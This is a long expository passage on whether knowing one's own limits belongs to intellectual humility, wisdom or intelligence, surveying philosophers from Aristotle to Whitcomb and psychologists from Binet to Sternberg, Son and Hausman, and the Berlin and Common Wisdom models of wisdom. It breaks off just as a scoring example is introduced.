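Whitcomb and colleagues argue that owning one's limitations is not always a virtue. They imagine a greedy manager who learns to own his limitations because his company promotes managers whose staff rate them as humble. He really does become humble, they say, but his humility is not an intellectual virtue, because he wants money and rank rather than truth or understanding. The same would be true of a surgeon who had trained himself to call for help purely to protect his career. A person can therefore know a limit,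 respond to it correctly, and still fall well short of wisdom.

### Humble, arrogant and servile

Limitations-owning concerns only a person's weaknesses, so somebody might own all of his and still boast endlessly about his strengths. Whitcomb and colleagues accept that such a person would be both humble and arrogant, but they deny that he could be fully rational. Suppose a woman's memory is worse than that of 5 per cent of people, and therefore better than that of roughly 95 per cent. If her attitudes are consistent and she owns the first fact, she will also own the second, without exaggerating it.

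This works for percentiles, but Whitcomb and colleagues' claim that every limitation has a corresponding strength is doubtful. The person with the worst memory in the world has a serious limitation and can't compare his memory favourably with anyone else's. He could also be consistent about his memory and still be arrogant about his chess.

Church and Barrett reject this concession. They say that if a friend told you Richard was a humble man and an arrogant jerk, you would think you had heard a contradiction, not that Richard was less than fully rational. They add that the account lets someone be both humble and servile, if she owns her limitations but fails to recognise her strengths, and that an appeal to rationality can't help with this. They seem to be wrong about that last point, because the woman who consistently owns both facts about her memory will neither underrate it nor boast about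 it. But few people are that consistent, so the objection about Richard remains.

How much Richard's case matters depends on whether he is humble and arrogant about the same thing. A man can easily be humble about astrophysics and arrogant about basketball. Church and Barrett think this unevenness is a further problem, since most arrogant people freely admit ignorance of something. Bruce the pretender might cheerfully own his ignorance of early nineteenth-century British literature because he thinks the subject is beneath him. Whitcomb and colleagues could answer that Bruce doesn't own this limitation, for the same reason that the student who shrugs off his bad essays doesn't own his.

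Church and Barrett prefer to define intellectual humility as "accurately tracking" how well supported one's beliefs are, or at least how well supported one could blamelessly take them to be. The qualification covers people like Mary, who rushes home because a friend who has always been honest tells her that her house is on fire. The friend is lying, but Mary isn't arrogant for trusting her. Church and Barrett also imagine a mother who admits that the evidence of her son's violent crimes is overwhelming but still can't believe he is guilty. They judge her humility by whether she sees how weak the support for his innocence is, which she does, and not by how firmly she believes in it.

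The man who pontificates about foreign policy sees this too, so the definition appears to count him as humble after all. Church and Barrett call humility the *virtue* of accurate tracking, which may exclude him, but only if "virtue" includes some requirement about how he behaves. The mother's case raises a similar difficulty. We may sympathise with her and agree that she isn't arrogant, but she would be a poor person to ask what the family should do about her son.

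Other critics object that limitations-owning neglects how humble people treat others, since we expect humble people to be respectful and generous in discussion and not to domineer. Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, replies that some of these qualities express other virtues, and that the rest belong to humility because owning one's limitations, properly described, already involves other people. Baehr acknowledges that the second reply requires a much broader idea of what a limitation is. A surgeon who knows every gap in her technique but talks over the nurses could then count as failing to own a limitation. This broader idea makes the account harder to test against cases, because a defender can answer a new counterexample by finding another limitation that the person has failed to own.

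### What theories of wisdom require

If wisdom requires intellectual humility, and humility includes owning one's limits, then a wise person must act on their limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports wide agreement across traditions that some form of intellectual humility is central to a wise person's character. But philosophers who set out conditions for wisdom differ widely over how much self-knowledge they require, and most say less about acting on it.

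Grimm (2015), in *Wisdom*, makes self-knowledge an explicit requirement. Wisdom is knowing how to live well, and Grimm divides this into three kinds of knowledge, each of them necessary:

1. knowledge of what is good or important for well-being
2. knowledge of where one stands in relation to it
3. knowledge of a strategy for obtaining it

The argument for the second condition is that people can't set out towards something without knowing where they are starting from. Suppose Smith knows that a loving, respectful marriage is important to his well-being and believes he has one, although his selfishness has been eroding it for years. He sees no problem, so he does nothing, and Grimm thinks he looks like a clear case of a fool. Grimm says the same of the craftsmen in the *Apology*, who valued knowledge of justice and goodness but did not look for it because they thought they had it.

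This condition is narrower than awareness of limits because it covers only what matters to a person's well-being, and wider because it also covers what is going well. Smith may be wrong about his mathematical ability without violating it, provided that mathematics doesn't matter much to his well-being. But he would violate it if he wrongly believed that his good marriage was failing. The condition also requires only knowledge. Grimm reserves complete wisdom for people who have attained what is good, of whom there may never have been any, and his three conditions are meant to describe people who are on the way there. A husband who knew that his marriage was in trouble and how to save it, but never tried, would meet all three, though it is hard to see how he is on the way to wisdom.

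Robert Nozick describes wisdom as the understanding that people need in order to live well. His list of what a wise person needs to understand includes one's unavoidable limitations, one's real motives and how to improve oneself. In the handbook chapter *Wisdom*, Whitcomb (2011) objects that several different sets of beliefs might each be enough for living well. In that case no set is essential, and nobody could be wise by Nozick's definition.

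The objection moves too fast. If the sets that are enough for living well are S₁, S₂ and so on up to Sₙ, then the essential beliefs are those that appear in all of them:

S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ

Many different sets can still share an element, just as bread recipes differ but all include flour. Knowledge of one's own limits could be that shared element, something every good life needs. But someone would have to show this, and there are apparent exceptions, such as a cheerful man with little insight into himself who lives well because he married a sensible woman and listens to her.

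Valerie Tiberius comes closest to requiring both knowledge and action. In the encyclopedia's summary, her wise person honestly examines how well she is living up to her own values and makes appropriate changes when she finds a conflict. This applies monitoring and control to a whole life. On this view, a person who saw every conflict clearly but changed nothing would not be wise.

On Sharon Ryan's theory, as Fileva and Tresan (2012) describe it in *Wisdom Beyond Rationality*, a wise person has justified beliefs about how to live and about many academic subjects, has very few unjustified beliefs, and "is sensitive to his or her limitations". She is also deeply committed to learning more and to living rationally. The condition about limitations matters because "very few unjustified beliefs" restricts only the number of such beliefs, and one can do a lot of damage. A man whose only unjustified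 belief is that he never makes mistakes would meet that restriction without being sensitive to his limitations. Shane Ryan, who adapts this part of the theory, requires the wise person to believe as she should in all but a few cases, which sometimes means suspending belief. This requires some awareness of limits, since people often suspend belief because they recognise that they can't settle a question. Both Ryans also require a commitment or disposition to live well, but not success.

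Fileva and Tresan doubt that any list of beliefs and commitments can capture wisdom. They describe the psychiatrist Leslie Farber, who was hosting a discussion group when a distinguished professor gave a talk that went nowhere. Farber listened for about twenty minutes, then broke in to ask what the professor himself thought. Fileva and Tresan argue that Farber could not have had a justified belief beforehand about how long to wait. He had to judge that on the spot and have the courage to be rude.

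Acting on a limit also takes more than knowing about it. A surgeon may know in general that he struggles with complicated cases but not know when to call for help during a particular operation. He may also have to accept losing face by calling. Someone can have the self-knowledge that Grimm or Sharon Ryan requires and still lack the judgment or courage to use it.

### A good adviser who thinks too well of himself

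We can test whether wisdom requires self-knowledge by imagining someone who seems wise but lacks it, such as a retired headmaster with an inflated view of himself. His neighbours bring him their quarrels, debts and troubles with their children. He listens well, and his advice is nearly always good.

Suppose first that he writes dreadful poems but thinks he is a fine poet. His neighbours have no reason to stop calling him wise. Most of the theories above allow a wise person to be ignorant of this kind of limit, although Sharon Ryan's clause, read strictly, might exclude him.

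Now suppose the headmaster thinks he is a patient husband, while his wife is afraid of his temper. He resembles Smith, so by Grimm's conditions he isn't wise. But Grimm requires self-knowledge because people need to know their starting point, and that reason applies to whoever is going to make the journey. Grimm makes a parallel point about communities, that nobody can advise one effectively without knowing how well it is doing. To advise a neighbour about her marriage, the headmaster has to understand her marriage, and he could do this very well without understanding his own. It seems natural to call him wise about other people's lives and foolish about his own, and so less wise than he would otherwise be. Only someone who thinks wisdom requires understanding one's own life would deny that he is wise at all.

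In a third version, he thinks his advice is never wrong. A widow tells him about pains in her chest, and he assures her they are only grief. This mistake about himself directly spoils his advice. Any adviser with ordinary knowledge will sometimes face a question he can't answer, and unless he recognises that he can't, he will answer it anyway. His good record might survive if his wife quietly sent the sick to a doctor before they reached him, but some of the credit for the advice would then belong to her.

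A wise person can be mistaken about many of their limits, but probably not about the limits of their judgment on the matters for which people call them wise. Whitcomb suggests that a being with godlike knowledge might be wise without any humility about what it doesn't know. But this being has hardly any ignorance to be aware of, so the example doesn't weaken the requirement for anyone who does have limits.

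Aristotle's great-souled man, in the fourth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, is a different sort of test because he rightly believes that he deserves great things, above all honour. Aristotle contrasts him with vain people, who claim more than they deserve, and small-souled people, who claim less. He calls the vain fools who are ignorant of themselves. Someone who deserves little and knows it is not great-souled either. Aristotle calls him *sophron*, the adjective for the virtue that Critias tried to define in the *Charmides*. The man with the bus times would be *sophron* in this sense.

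Aristotle makes accurate self-assessment part of an outstanding character, but his great-souled man mostly assesses his own worth. He is worse at acknowledging his dependence on others. He likes to give help but is ashamed to receive it, remembers the favours he gives better than those he receives, and asks for little or nothing. A great-souled surgeon would hurry to help a colleague in the operating theatre but hate to ask for help himself. In Whitcomb and colleagues' terms, he has proper pride but may not own his limitations.

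Aristotle thinks that greatness of soul requires the other virtues and that nobody can be fully virtuous without practical wisdom, so he has to regard the great-souled man as practically wise. One can agree with Aristotle that a wise person may have a high opinion of herself and still think that the great-souled man has something to learn about asking for help.

### Knowing and not acting

Whitcomb uses the case of a depressed sage to test whether a wise person has to act. The man was wise and wanted to live well until a drug he needed for an otherwise fatal illness made him deeply depressed. Because he can still give good advice, Whitcomb thinks it would be unfair to say that the drug has destroyed his wisdom, and suggests that his doctor need not mention loss of wisdom among the risks. Whitcomb makes a similar argument about a sage whom someone has forced into heroin addiction.

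Both men may understand their condition perfectly and be unable to do much about it. If they are still wise, then wisdom does not require acting on one's limits. The depressed man might not even need an accurate view of himself to be wise. If his illness convinced him that his advice was worthless, people who had followed it and found it good would think he was wrong about this but still wise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests in reply that a wise person with depression would still value a good life and try to get help. That is reasonable to expect of many depressed people, but it doesn't answer the case of someone too ill to try. The encyclopedia also replies that knowing how to live well and refusing to try seems deeply irrational. This reply is stronger, but refusing is different from being unable. Whitcomb's examples are appealing in large part because a drug is to blame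 and because the first man, at least, lived by what he knew until he took it.

A better test case is a healthy man who knows that his temper is ruining his marriage and knows what would help, but hasn't bothered to do it for thirty years. Whitcomb should be willing to call the man wise if the man knows enough, since he says the same of Mephistopheles, the devil who uses his understanding of how to live well to lead Faust into a bad life. Fileva and Tresan disagree. They think people can misuse intelligence or wit but not wisdom, because using it well is part of the idea of wisdom. The dispute is about whether wisdom is a body of knowledge, which a person can have without using, or a virtue, which has to show in how a person lives when nothing prevents it.

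Ordinary usage favours the second view, at least for limits as serious as this one. If the man with the temper gave us good advice about our own marriages, we might take it, but we would probably say that he failed to live by what he knew, and few of us would call him wise. The second view still allows some lapses. A wise student might cram for an exam, or even several, and regret it each time. It would be harder to call her wise if she knew exactly why she crammed and what would stop her, wanted to remember what she had learned, and never tried anything else.

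## Do theories of intelligence include knowing one's limits?

Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon, who published the first practical intelligence test in Paris in 1905, came to regard self-criticism as part of intelligence. Their book *The Intelligence of the Feeble-Minded* (1909 in French, 1916 in English) describes intelligent thought as keeping a direction, adapting means to a goal and correcting itself. Someone who walks into a room and forgets what he came for has lost direction. Adaptation is trying out possibilities, as a locksmith tries the likelier keys on his ring. Correction, which they also call "auto-criticism", is judging one's own attempts and rejecting the ones that won't work. They thought no adaptation could succeed without it.

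Binet and Simon developed this theory largely by studying adults with severe intellectual disabilities, whom doctors of the time classed as "imbeciles". One man, told to copy the letter "a", scribbled a shapeless mass and smiled at it with satisfaction. Some who could not tell the time replied that it was exactly eleven o'clock. A person shown a one-franc piece might call it two francs and a minute later two sous. Binet and Simon coined the word *n'importequisme*, "no-matter-whatism", for this readiness to give any answer, which they thought depended on not realising that the answer was inadequate.

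The patients may have realised more than their answers suggested. Binet and Simon blame some of the wild answers on "an excess of deference", and admit that they had pressed patients with questions that were too hard for them. Left alone, the patients made fewer blunders. A man who says "eleven o'clock" to please a doctor may know that he can't read a clock. Binet and Simon also saw that correcting oneself takes more than judgment, because a person has to stop what he is doing, which they thought required will. Psychologists now make much the same distinction between monitoring one's thinking and controlling it.

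In *Les idées modernes sur les enfants* (1909), a book for general readers, Binet summed up intelligence in four words: comprehension, invention, direction and "censure", meaning criticism of one's own ideas. He found all four weak in schoolchildren of eight or nine. Such children often don't notice that they don't understand, and they accept the most absurd answers to their own questions. Socrates said something similar about the politician, but Binet was describing an immaturity that most children outgrow.

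Lewis Terman, who revised Binet's intelligence scale at Stanford University in 1916, listed "the power of auto-criticism" among the three features that Binet's conception of intelligence emphasised. He thought this conception covered the most important elements of rival definitions. He also thought that particular tests involved self-criticism. In one, a child has to reassemble a divided rectangle and must judge whether the result matches the model. Ten-year-olds had to say what was absurd in a statement, and Terman let them correct themselves. But neither Binet's list nor Terman's includes a test in which children say which of their own answers are probably wrong.

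Binet and Simon also gave self-criticism a limited role. They thought people choose their goals mostly through emotion and instinct, and that the proper work of intelligence is finding the means. A surgeon can therefore use self-criticism to recognize that her technique is failing, but not that her patient would be better off at home. Socrates found that second kind of knowledge missing from Critias's science.

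### Correcting a lapse and knowing a limit

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle reached a similar view in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) by considering how people use the word "intelligent". He points out that a well-regulated clock keeps good time and a well-drilled circus seal performs its tricks flawlessly, yet we don't call either intelligent. An intelligent person applies standards to what she is doing. She is "ready to detect and correct lapses", to improve on her successes and to learn from other people's examples.

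Ryle denied that acting intelligently requires a second, hidden act behind the visible one. A clown who trips on purpose is doing a single thing. If every intelligent act had to follow an intelligent act of considering what to do, that earlier act would need another before it, and nobody could begin. This regress isn't a problem for monitoring as psychologists describe it, since they don't suppose that people check every check. But if Ryle is right, someone can correct herself without being able to explain how. His example is a wit who can distinguish good jokes from bad ones but has no recipe for either.

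A readiness to correct errors is not enough for intelligence. Some clocks reset themselves every night by radio signal, and they are no more intelligent than the clock in Ryle's example. Ryle could reasonably answer that a clock isn't trying to get anything right, but then intelligence depends on trying to get things right as well as on correcting errors.

A lapse, which is a failure to do something one can do, such as tying a familiar knot, also differs from a limit, which is something one can't do, or can't do reliably. The brilliant surgeon may notice and fix every loose stitch without seeing that the operation is beyond her, and she would still be operating intelligently by Ryle's standard. Binet and Simon's examples include both kinds of failure. The man with the scribbled "a" could see that it was wrong if they insisted, but the people who said "eleven o'clock" could not tell the time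 at all.

Ryle's view doesn't help decide between intelligence and wisdom either, because his list of intelligence words includes "wise", "prudent" and "judicious" as well as "clever" and "quick-witted". He can make self-correction part of intelligence in this broad sense without saying whether it belongs to cleverness or wisdom.

### Seven steps in solving a problem

Robert Sternberg gave self-monitoring a more exact place in his theory of intelligence. He called the processes that plan, monitor and evaluate a person's thinking "metacomponents", and distinguished them from those that carry out the plan or acquire new knowledge. There are seven metacomponents, and *Meta-Intelligence* (Sternberg, Glaveanu and colleagues, 2021) includes a problem to try them on.

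A company called Vaccimax is developing a vaccine during a pandemic. It can't afford its main trial on humans, and its outdated equipment may not produce enough vaccine of the necessary purity. Of 200 people who have had the vaccine, 10 were ill a month later, which suggests a failure rate of 5 per cent. A foreign firm offers to sell the vaccine in its own country, under different regulations, for half the profits, and to keep the arrangement confidential. Cheryl James, the chief operating officer, has to decide whether to accept. She might go through the seven steps like this:

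1. **Recognising that there is a problem.** The offer would bring in the money, so she could easily sign and think no more about it.
2. **Defining the problem.** She first thinks the company is short of cash, then realises that it also doesn't know how well the vaccine works.
3. **Allocating resources.** She gives two days to the data before spending any time on lenders.
4. **Representing the problem.** She writes *r* for the proportion of similar people who would have fallen ill without the vaccine. The vaccine then prevented a fraction 1 − 0.05/*r* of the illness. If *r* was 0.10, it prevented half. If *r* was 0.05, it did nothing.
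5. **Forming a strategy.** She decides to look for a comparison group, and for an investor who might pay for a proper trial.
6. **Monitoring the strategy.** Halfway through, she notices that the comparison group is much younger than the people who had the vaccine.
7. **Evaluating the strategy.** Afterwards she asks whether the comparison answered her question, and what she would do differently.

Cheryl makes progress because she sees that she doesn't know *r*. Sternberg and colleagues likewise say that without a control group nobody can conclude that the failure rate was 5 per cent. But *r* is unknown to everybody, so she could notice the gap without any particular insight into herself. If she also realised that she was weak at statistics and asked someone to check her formula, she would show awareness of her own limits.

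Sternberg's later theory of "successful intelligence" explicitly includes knowing one's limits. In a passage that Son and Hausman quote, he says intelligence involves people making the most of their strengths while they "recognize their weaknesses and find ways to correct or compensate for them". That covers both monitoring and control. It also comes close to Whitcomb and colleagues' account of owning one's limitations, except that Sternberg doesn't require regret.

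Including so much makes the idea of intelligence very broad. If it covers whatever helps people achieve their aims in life, punctuality and charm could count as part of it too. Sternberg also uses the same metacomponents to explain wisdom. In the vaccine example, Cheryl could apply all seven steps to whether the deal would endanger patients abroad, and Sternberg and colleagues would describe her as looking at the problem through the "window" of wisdom. They think the executive processes are largely the same and only the purposes differ. In an article on higher cognitive processes, Sternberg goes further and calls intelligence, creativity and wisdom "human-made inventions" that people treat as natural kinds. If he is right, self-monitoring belongs to both intelligence and wisdom, and we would need to know what someone was using it for to tell which she was showing.

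### Stanovich's reflective mind

The psychologist Keith Stanovich agrees that people need to check their own thinking, but he considers this habit part of rationality rather than intelligence. He divides the mind into three parts. The autonomous mind produces fast, automatic responses. The algorithmic mind does deliberate reasoning, and IQ tests measure how efficiently it works. The reflective mind consists of a person's goals, beliefs and habits of thinking, which determine whether she accepts her automatic response or stops to reason.

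A well-known puzzle shows the difference. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball's price, *b*, is 5 cents, because *b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10. The answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. Many people who give that answer could easily do the algebra. On Stanovich's account, they have the algorithmic ability but don't use it, because nothing prompts them to doubt their first answer.

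Stanovich says the habits of the reflective mind include gathering information before making up one's mind and matching the strength of an opinion to the evidence for it. He and his colleagues have also devised a test of rationality, part of which measures how well people's confidence matches what they know. People need these habits much less on an IQ test, because the examiner has already pointed out the problem and they know that they should try hard.

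This division depends on using "intelligence" to mean what IQ tests measure. Stanovich defends that usage by arguing that broader definitions give the tests credit for good qualities they don't assess. That is a sensible reason to use the word narrowly, but someone who prefers Binet's definition isn't wrong about how the mind works.

Not all awareness of limits fits on the reflective side, either. A reflective student may check her proof conscientiously and still miss an error because the mathematics is too hard for her. She has the habit of checking but lacks the ability to tell whether she is right. That ability seems much closer to what Stanovich calls algorithmic.

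### Why IQ scores can be high without it

Raven's Standard Progressive Matrices, one of the most widely used intelligence tests, consists of 60 patterns, each with a piece missing. The person chooses the missing piece from six or eight options, and the examiner counts the correct choices:

score = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*₆₀

Here each *x* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose two people each get 45 of 60 questions right. One knows which 15 answers were guesses, while the other is certain of all 60. They get the same score because the sum doesn't include confidence.

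Researchers who want to study self-monitoring therefore have to measure it separately. Song, Loyal and Lond (2021), in *Metacognitive Awareness Scale, Domain Specific (MCAS-DS)*, gave the matrices to 98 adults, then asked them to fill in a questionnaire about how they had approached the puzzles and to say how confident they were in their answers. They waited until the end partly because interrupting people can change how they perform. According to earlier work they cite, even asking people to rate their confidence can affect their scores on the matrices. Anyone adding self-assessment to a standard test would have to deal with that problem.

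The Wechsler scales, which psychologists use to test individual adults and children, cover a wider range of tasks. People define words, say how two things are alike, copy designs with coloured blocks, repeat strings of digits and match symbols against the clock. The examiner scores them for correctness and sometimes for speed. David Wechsler's own idea of intelligence was much broader. In a passage that Son and Hausman quote, he says it has to do with the "appropriateness, effectiveness, and worthwhileness" of what people do or want to do. No subtest measures "worthwhileness", which sounds a good deal like wisdom. It would bring in the choice of goals, which Binet and Simon left out.

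The statistical models behind the tests leave out self-assessment too. To build one, researchers give many tests to many people and look for groups of scores that rise and fall together. The widely used Cattell-Horn-Carroll model puts general ability at the top and broad abilities below it, such as fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, short-term memory and processing speed. Each broad ability covers several narrower skills. Knowing one's limits isn't one of the broad abilities. But this method can only find patterns in the scores researchers give it, so it can't rule out that an ability they never tested is part of intelligence.

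Test makers also discard tasks whose results don't correlate with the rest. Terman kept a task only if children who did well on the whole scale passed it decidedly more often than children who did badly. That rule would have excluded a test of self-criticism that didn't correlate with the other scores, even though Binet's theory called for one.

Self-checking can still raise a person's score indirectly, because someone who sees that her answer doesn't fit the pattern may try another. But on many tests she can do little with an accurate opinion of herself. Son and Hausman describe a study in which people did equally well on multiple-choice questions with and without the option "none of the above", although they felt much less confident about the questions that had it. Their mistaken doubts did them little harm because they had few ways of acting on them. In another study, students taking digital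 maths tests sometimes guessed rapidly. Personalised reminders to make an effort got them to spend longer on the problems but didn't improve their scores. The students seem to have known which problems they couldn't solve, but that knowledge earned them no marks.

The brilliant surgeon might score very highly on any of these tests. They don't require her to decide whether to take on a problem or when to call for help, which are the decisions she gets wrong in the operating theatre.

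### The case against including it

Son and Hausman reject the idea that metacognition is a type of intelligence or an indicator of it. They distinguish cognitive abilities, such as noticing patterns and mentally rotating shapes, from "expressions of intelligence", such as doing well in a chemistry test or becoming an expert plumber. In their view, accurate metacognition connects the two by helping people express their intelligence, but is not itself an expression of intelligence.

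Son and Hausman's argument rests partly on how common overconfidence is. People of every level of ability are overconfident, including tournament chess players who have had years of feedback on their play, and Son and Hausman ask whether we can call all these people unintelligent. We can't, so accurate self-assessment isn't essential to intelligence, but it could still be one part among many, as memory span is. Overconfidence is also a crude measure of self-knowledge. A chess player who overrates her general strength may still know exactly which endgames she plays badly.

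Their other main argument is that metacognitive accuracy depends on many things unrelated to intelligence, such as mood. We don't think people with depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder are more intelligent just because they are less overconfident.

Metacognition can vary with a person's state of mind and still be part of intelligence, because nearly every ability that intelligence includes varies in this way. Son and Hausman themselves cite research in which students did worse on a test when they expected it to be hard than when they expected the same test to be easy. Anxiety and lack of sleep can also affect reasoning and memory. Gignac and Szodorai's definition of intelligence allows for this variation because it refers only to what a person can do at her best. One could define the ability to judge one's own work in the same way.

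A better version of the argument would rely on the direction of the effect. Depression often makes it harder to concentrate and remember, so it would be odd if one part of intelligence improved while the others got worse. But people can become less overconfident without getting better at judging themselves. Suppose a student gets 60 answers right out of 100. She guesses 75 when she is in good spirits and 62 when she is depressed. Her error falls from 15 to 2, yet she may be no better at picking out the 40 wrong answers. Her mood lowered an estimate that was too high, which brought it closer to the truth.

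Social setting can distort estimates too. In one study that Son and Hausman describe, women gave lower estimates than men of their scores on a scientific reasoning quiz, although the two groups did about equally well. The students' general opinion of their own scientific ability predicted their estimates, so they seem to have judged their performance partly by that opinion.

This is a good reason not to measure someone's intelligence by her opinion of herself. It is a much weaker reason to say that the ability to judge one's own work is no part of intelligence. A vocabulary test in a foreign language would also be a poor measure of intelligence, but psychologists still count vocabulary as part of what they call crystallised intelligence.

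Son and Hausman add that misjudging oneself can be useful. People who overestimate their chances as business owners are more likely to start a business, and cancer patients who think they are healthier than others with a similar prognosis have shown less distress. But starting a business doesn't mean succeeding in it, and an ability can be part of intelligence without always being useful.

They don't keep to this position consistently. When they discuss students who do badly in an exam, they write that "the true sign of intelligence" would be for the students to recognise that their results didn't match their expectations and to change how they study. That makes metacognition an indicator of intelligence, and apparently an expression of it. Perhaps they mean only that such students would be using their intelligence well, but it is still natural to call a student intelligent for doing this,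 and their theory gives no clear reason not to.

Calling metacognition a bridge doesn't settle whether it is part of intelligence, since something can help a whole to work and also be part of it. A football captain, for example, helps the team to win and is also one of its players. To show that metacognition is separate from intelligence, Son and Hausman would need a definition of intelligence that excludes it for some independent reason.

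Gignac and Szodorai's definition seems to include some metacognition, because it is about achieving novel goals. A person pursuing a novel goal can't rely on practice and will probably have to try several approaches. If she couldn't tell when an attempt was failing, she would reach the goal mainly by luck. The definition therefore seems to require some ability to monitor one's progress on a task. It doesn't require her to know that she is bad at statistics or gets careless late at night, although knowing this might help.

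### Ability and the use of ability

Son and Hausman support their view with two models of intelligence that separate what people are capable of from what they achieve. Cesare Cornoldi distinguishes the basic structure of intelligence from its uses. The structure includes fairly automatic processes, such as decoding written words, and more controlled ones, such as understanding a text. Metacognition mainly affects the controlled processes. A reader who notices that she has lost the thread can go back a paragraph or look up a term, but she has little to decide when she recognises the word "cat". Cornoldi calls metacognition "the most critical variable" in making basic intelligence applicable to real life.

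Phillip Ackerman distinguishes intellectual potential, such as general reasoning ability, from the knowledge and skill that people develop through years of effort, which he thinks matter more in everyday life. Two trainee surgeons might have equal potential and practise for the same number of hours, but one repeats the stitches she already does well while the other works on those she keeps getting wrong. The second will probably become the better surgeon. Ackerman's model doesn't explicitly mention metacognition, but Son and Hausman add it, reasonably arguing that people have to judge what they know to decide what to practise.

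Neither model fully supports their conclusion. Ackerman's leaves the question open. Cornoldi puts metacognition outside the basic structure, but he still includes it in a model of intelligence and says it makes possible the *use* of intelligence. Whether he has excluded it depends on whether "intelligence" means the structure alone or the structure in use. Ryle, who thought intelligence lay in how people perform, would have chosen the second meaning.

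Marcel Veenman, a psychologist who studies how students regulate their own learning, turned the dispute into something that researchers can test. He set out three ways in which metacognitive skill might be related to intellectual ability, and each makes a different prediction about how well students learn:

| Possible relation | Do abler students have more metacognitive skill? | Does the skill help to predict learning once ability is known? |
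|---|---|---|
| The skill is part of ability | Yes | No |
| The two are independent | No | Yes |
| The two overlap | Yes, to some extent | Yes |

Veenman's own studies mostly supported the third, which he called the mixed model. This model fits Son and Hausman's description of metacognition and intelligence as "related but distinct".

But "ability" in the table means ability as measured by existing tests, which don't include self-assessment. If metacognitive skill predicts learning over and above a test score, it may be separate from intelligence, or it may be a part of intelligence that the test doesn't measure. For example, if a psychologist removed every memory task from an IQ battery, memory might well help to predict students' learning over and above their new scores. It would then look like a separate quality that helps intelligent people learn.

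## How do psychologists define and test wisdom?

In many tests of wisdom, raters give marks for acknowledging what one doesn't know, because the psychologists who designed these tests had included this in their definition of wisdom. People taking intelligence tests get no marks for knowing which of their answers were guesses.

When psychologists began to study wisdom around 1980, some asked ordinary people to describe wise people, while others consulted experts and classical texts (Ardelt, 2023, *Measuring Wisdom and Its Relation to Character and Virtues*). The first formal definition with an accompanying test appeared in 1990. Since then, there have been almost as many definitions as research teams (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023, *Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research*).

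### Where awareness of limits comes in

In 1990, the psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin defined wisdom as expertise in the "fundamental pragmatics of life", meaning how lives go and how to conduct them. In this Berlin model, a wise person knows a lot about human nature and has good strategies for handling life's problems. She also bears in mind that people's circumstances and values differ, and that nobody making a decision has all the relevant information. Baltes's group called this last quality "recognition and management of uncertainty". It resembles monitoring and control, since she has to notice the uncertainty and have a way to deal with it. But much of this uncertainty is the same for everybody, so she can recognise it without much insight into herself.

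A later version, the Bremen model, is about wisdom in one's own life. Researchers ask people to describe what they are like as a friend, including their weaknesses, the reasons for their behaviour and what they would like to change. Their answers cover faults of character, which the Berlin test mostly leaves out. The retired headmaster who understood his neighbours' marriages but not his own might do well on the Berlin test and badly on the Bremen one. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant* (Glück and Weststrate, 2022) cites a study in which people's scores on the two tests correlated only weakly (0.27).

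Igor Grossmann, at the University of Waterloo in Canada, studies "wise reasoning", ways of thinking that help people through social conflicts. His model has four components: intellectual humility, seeing other people's perspectives, integrating those perspectives, and recognising uncertainty and change. Awareness of limits makes up a larger share of this model than of any of the others, but it is still only one component.

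Monika Ardelt thinks Baltes and Grossmann both left out an important part of wisdom, emotional skills, according to the Center for Practical Wisdom's *Wisdom in the News*. Her model has three dimensions. The cognitive dimension is a desire to understand life, which includes understanding the limits of knowledge. The reflective dimension is a willingness to look at things from several sides, and so to get past one's own biases and blind spots. The third is compassion. Awareness of limits is part of the first two, but under her model someone who had plenty of it and didn't care about other people would not be wise.

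Sternberg's balance theory defines wisdom by the solutions people reach. A wise solution balances a person's own interests against those of other people and the wider world, for a common good, in both the short and the long term. It also balances adapting to a situation, changing it and leaving it. Awareness of limits has no separate place in the theory and would help only as a means to a wise solution, since people who overrate their understanding of a quarrel will probably balance the interests in it badly.

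The MORE Life Experience Model mainly describes how people become wise. Many people go through a divorce or a serious illness without growing wiser. According to the model, those who do grow wiser have certain resources: they can manage uncertainty and events they can't control, they are open to new perspectives, they are reflective, and they are sensitive to emotions and can regulate them. In this view, recognising how little one knows or controls is partly a condition for becoming wise, and wise people keep doing it.

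In 2019 a group of wisdom researchers formed a task force to settle on a shared definition. Their Common Wisdom Model, published the following year, describes wisdom as morally grounded reasoning about situations that can affect other people. The reasoning includes intellectual humility, taking several perspectives and adapting to the context. The moral part includes balancing one's own interests with those of others, pursuing the truth and recognising a shared humanity. A confidence trickster may know what he has yet to find out about a victim's savings and may understand her point of view, but he isn't wise under this model because his reasoning lacks the moral part.

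Most of the other models also include some concern for other people, though the Berlin criteria require little more than tolerance of different values. So psychologists agree with the philosophers who denied that awareness of ignorance is enough for wisdom. But they mostly reach that conclusion by how they define wisdom, not by finding people who are aware of their ignorance and lack the other components.

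Judith Glück replied to the Common Wisdom Model with an example from her own life. After more than twenty years of research, she can answer a difficult problem in a way that raters would probably call wise, and she thinks she is quite skilled at knowing the limits of her knowledge. But in family conflicts and useless meetings she sometimes yells, slams doors and curses, or at least wants to. She thinks the model describes wise reasoning very well but may miss what people need to behave wisely.

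She and Weststrate tried to supply this with a model they published in 2022. Its cognitive components are knowledge, metacognitive capacities and self-reflection, and awareness of limits belongs mostly to the last two. The other three components are an exploratory attitude, concern for others and emotional regulation. In a hard situation, these determine how much use a person can make of the cognitive components. For instance, a surgeon may know that he needs help but be too flustered or embarrassed to call for it.

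Glück and Weststrate also distinguish the components of wisdom, which include metacognition, from qualities that accompany it. Life satisfaction and gratitude may result from wisdom, and could therefore be signs of it, without being part of it. Some intelligence is probably necessary for wisdom, but they expect more of it to make little difference beyond a certain threshold.

### Scoring an answer

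In a performance test, people talk or write about a difficult problem, and trained raters score their responses. For example, Baltes's team asked people what they would say to a close friend who had decided to die by suicide, and scored each answer from 0 to 7 on the five Berlin criteria, according to Knowable Magazine.

Another Berlin problem concerns a 15-year-old girl who wants to move out of the family home immediately. Suppose somebody answers like this:

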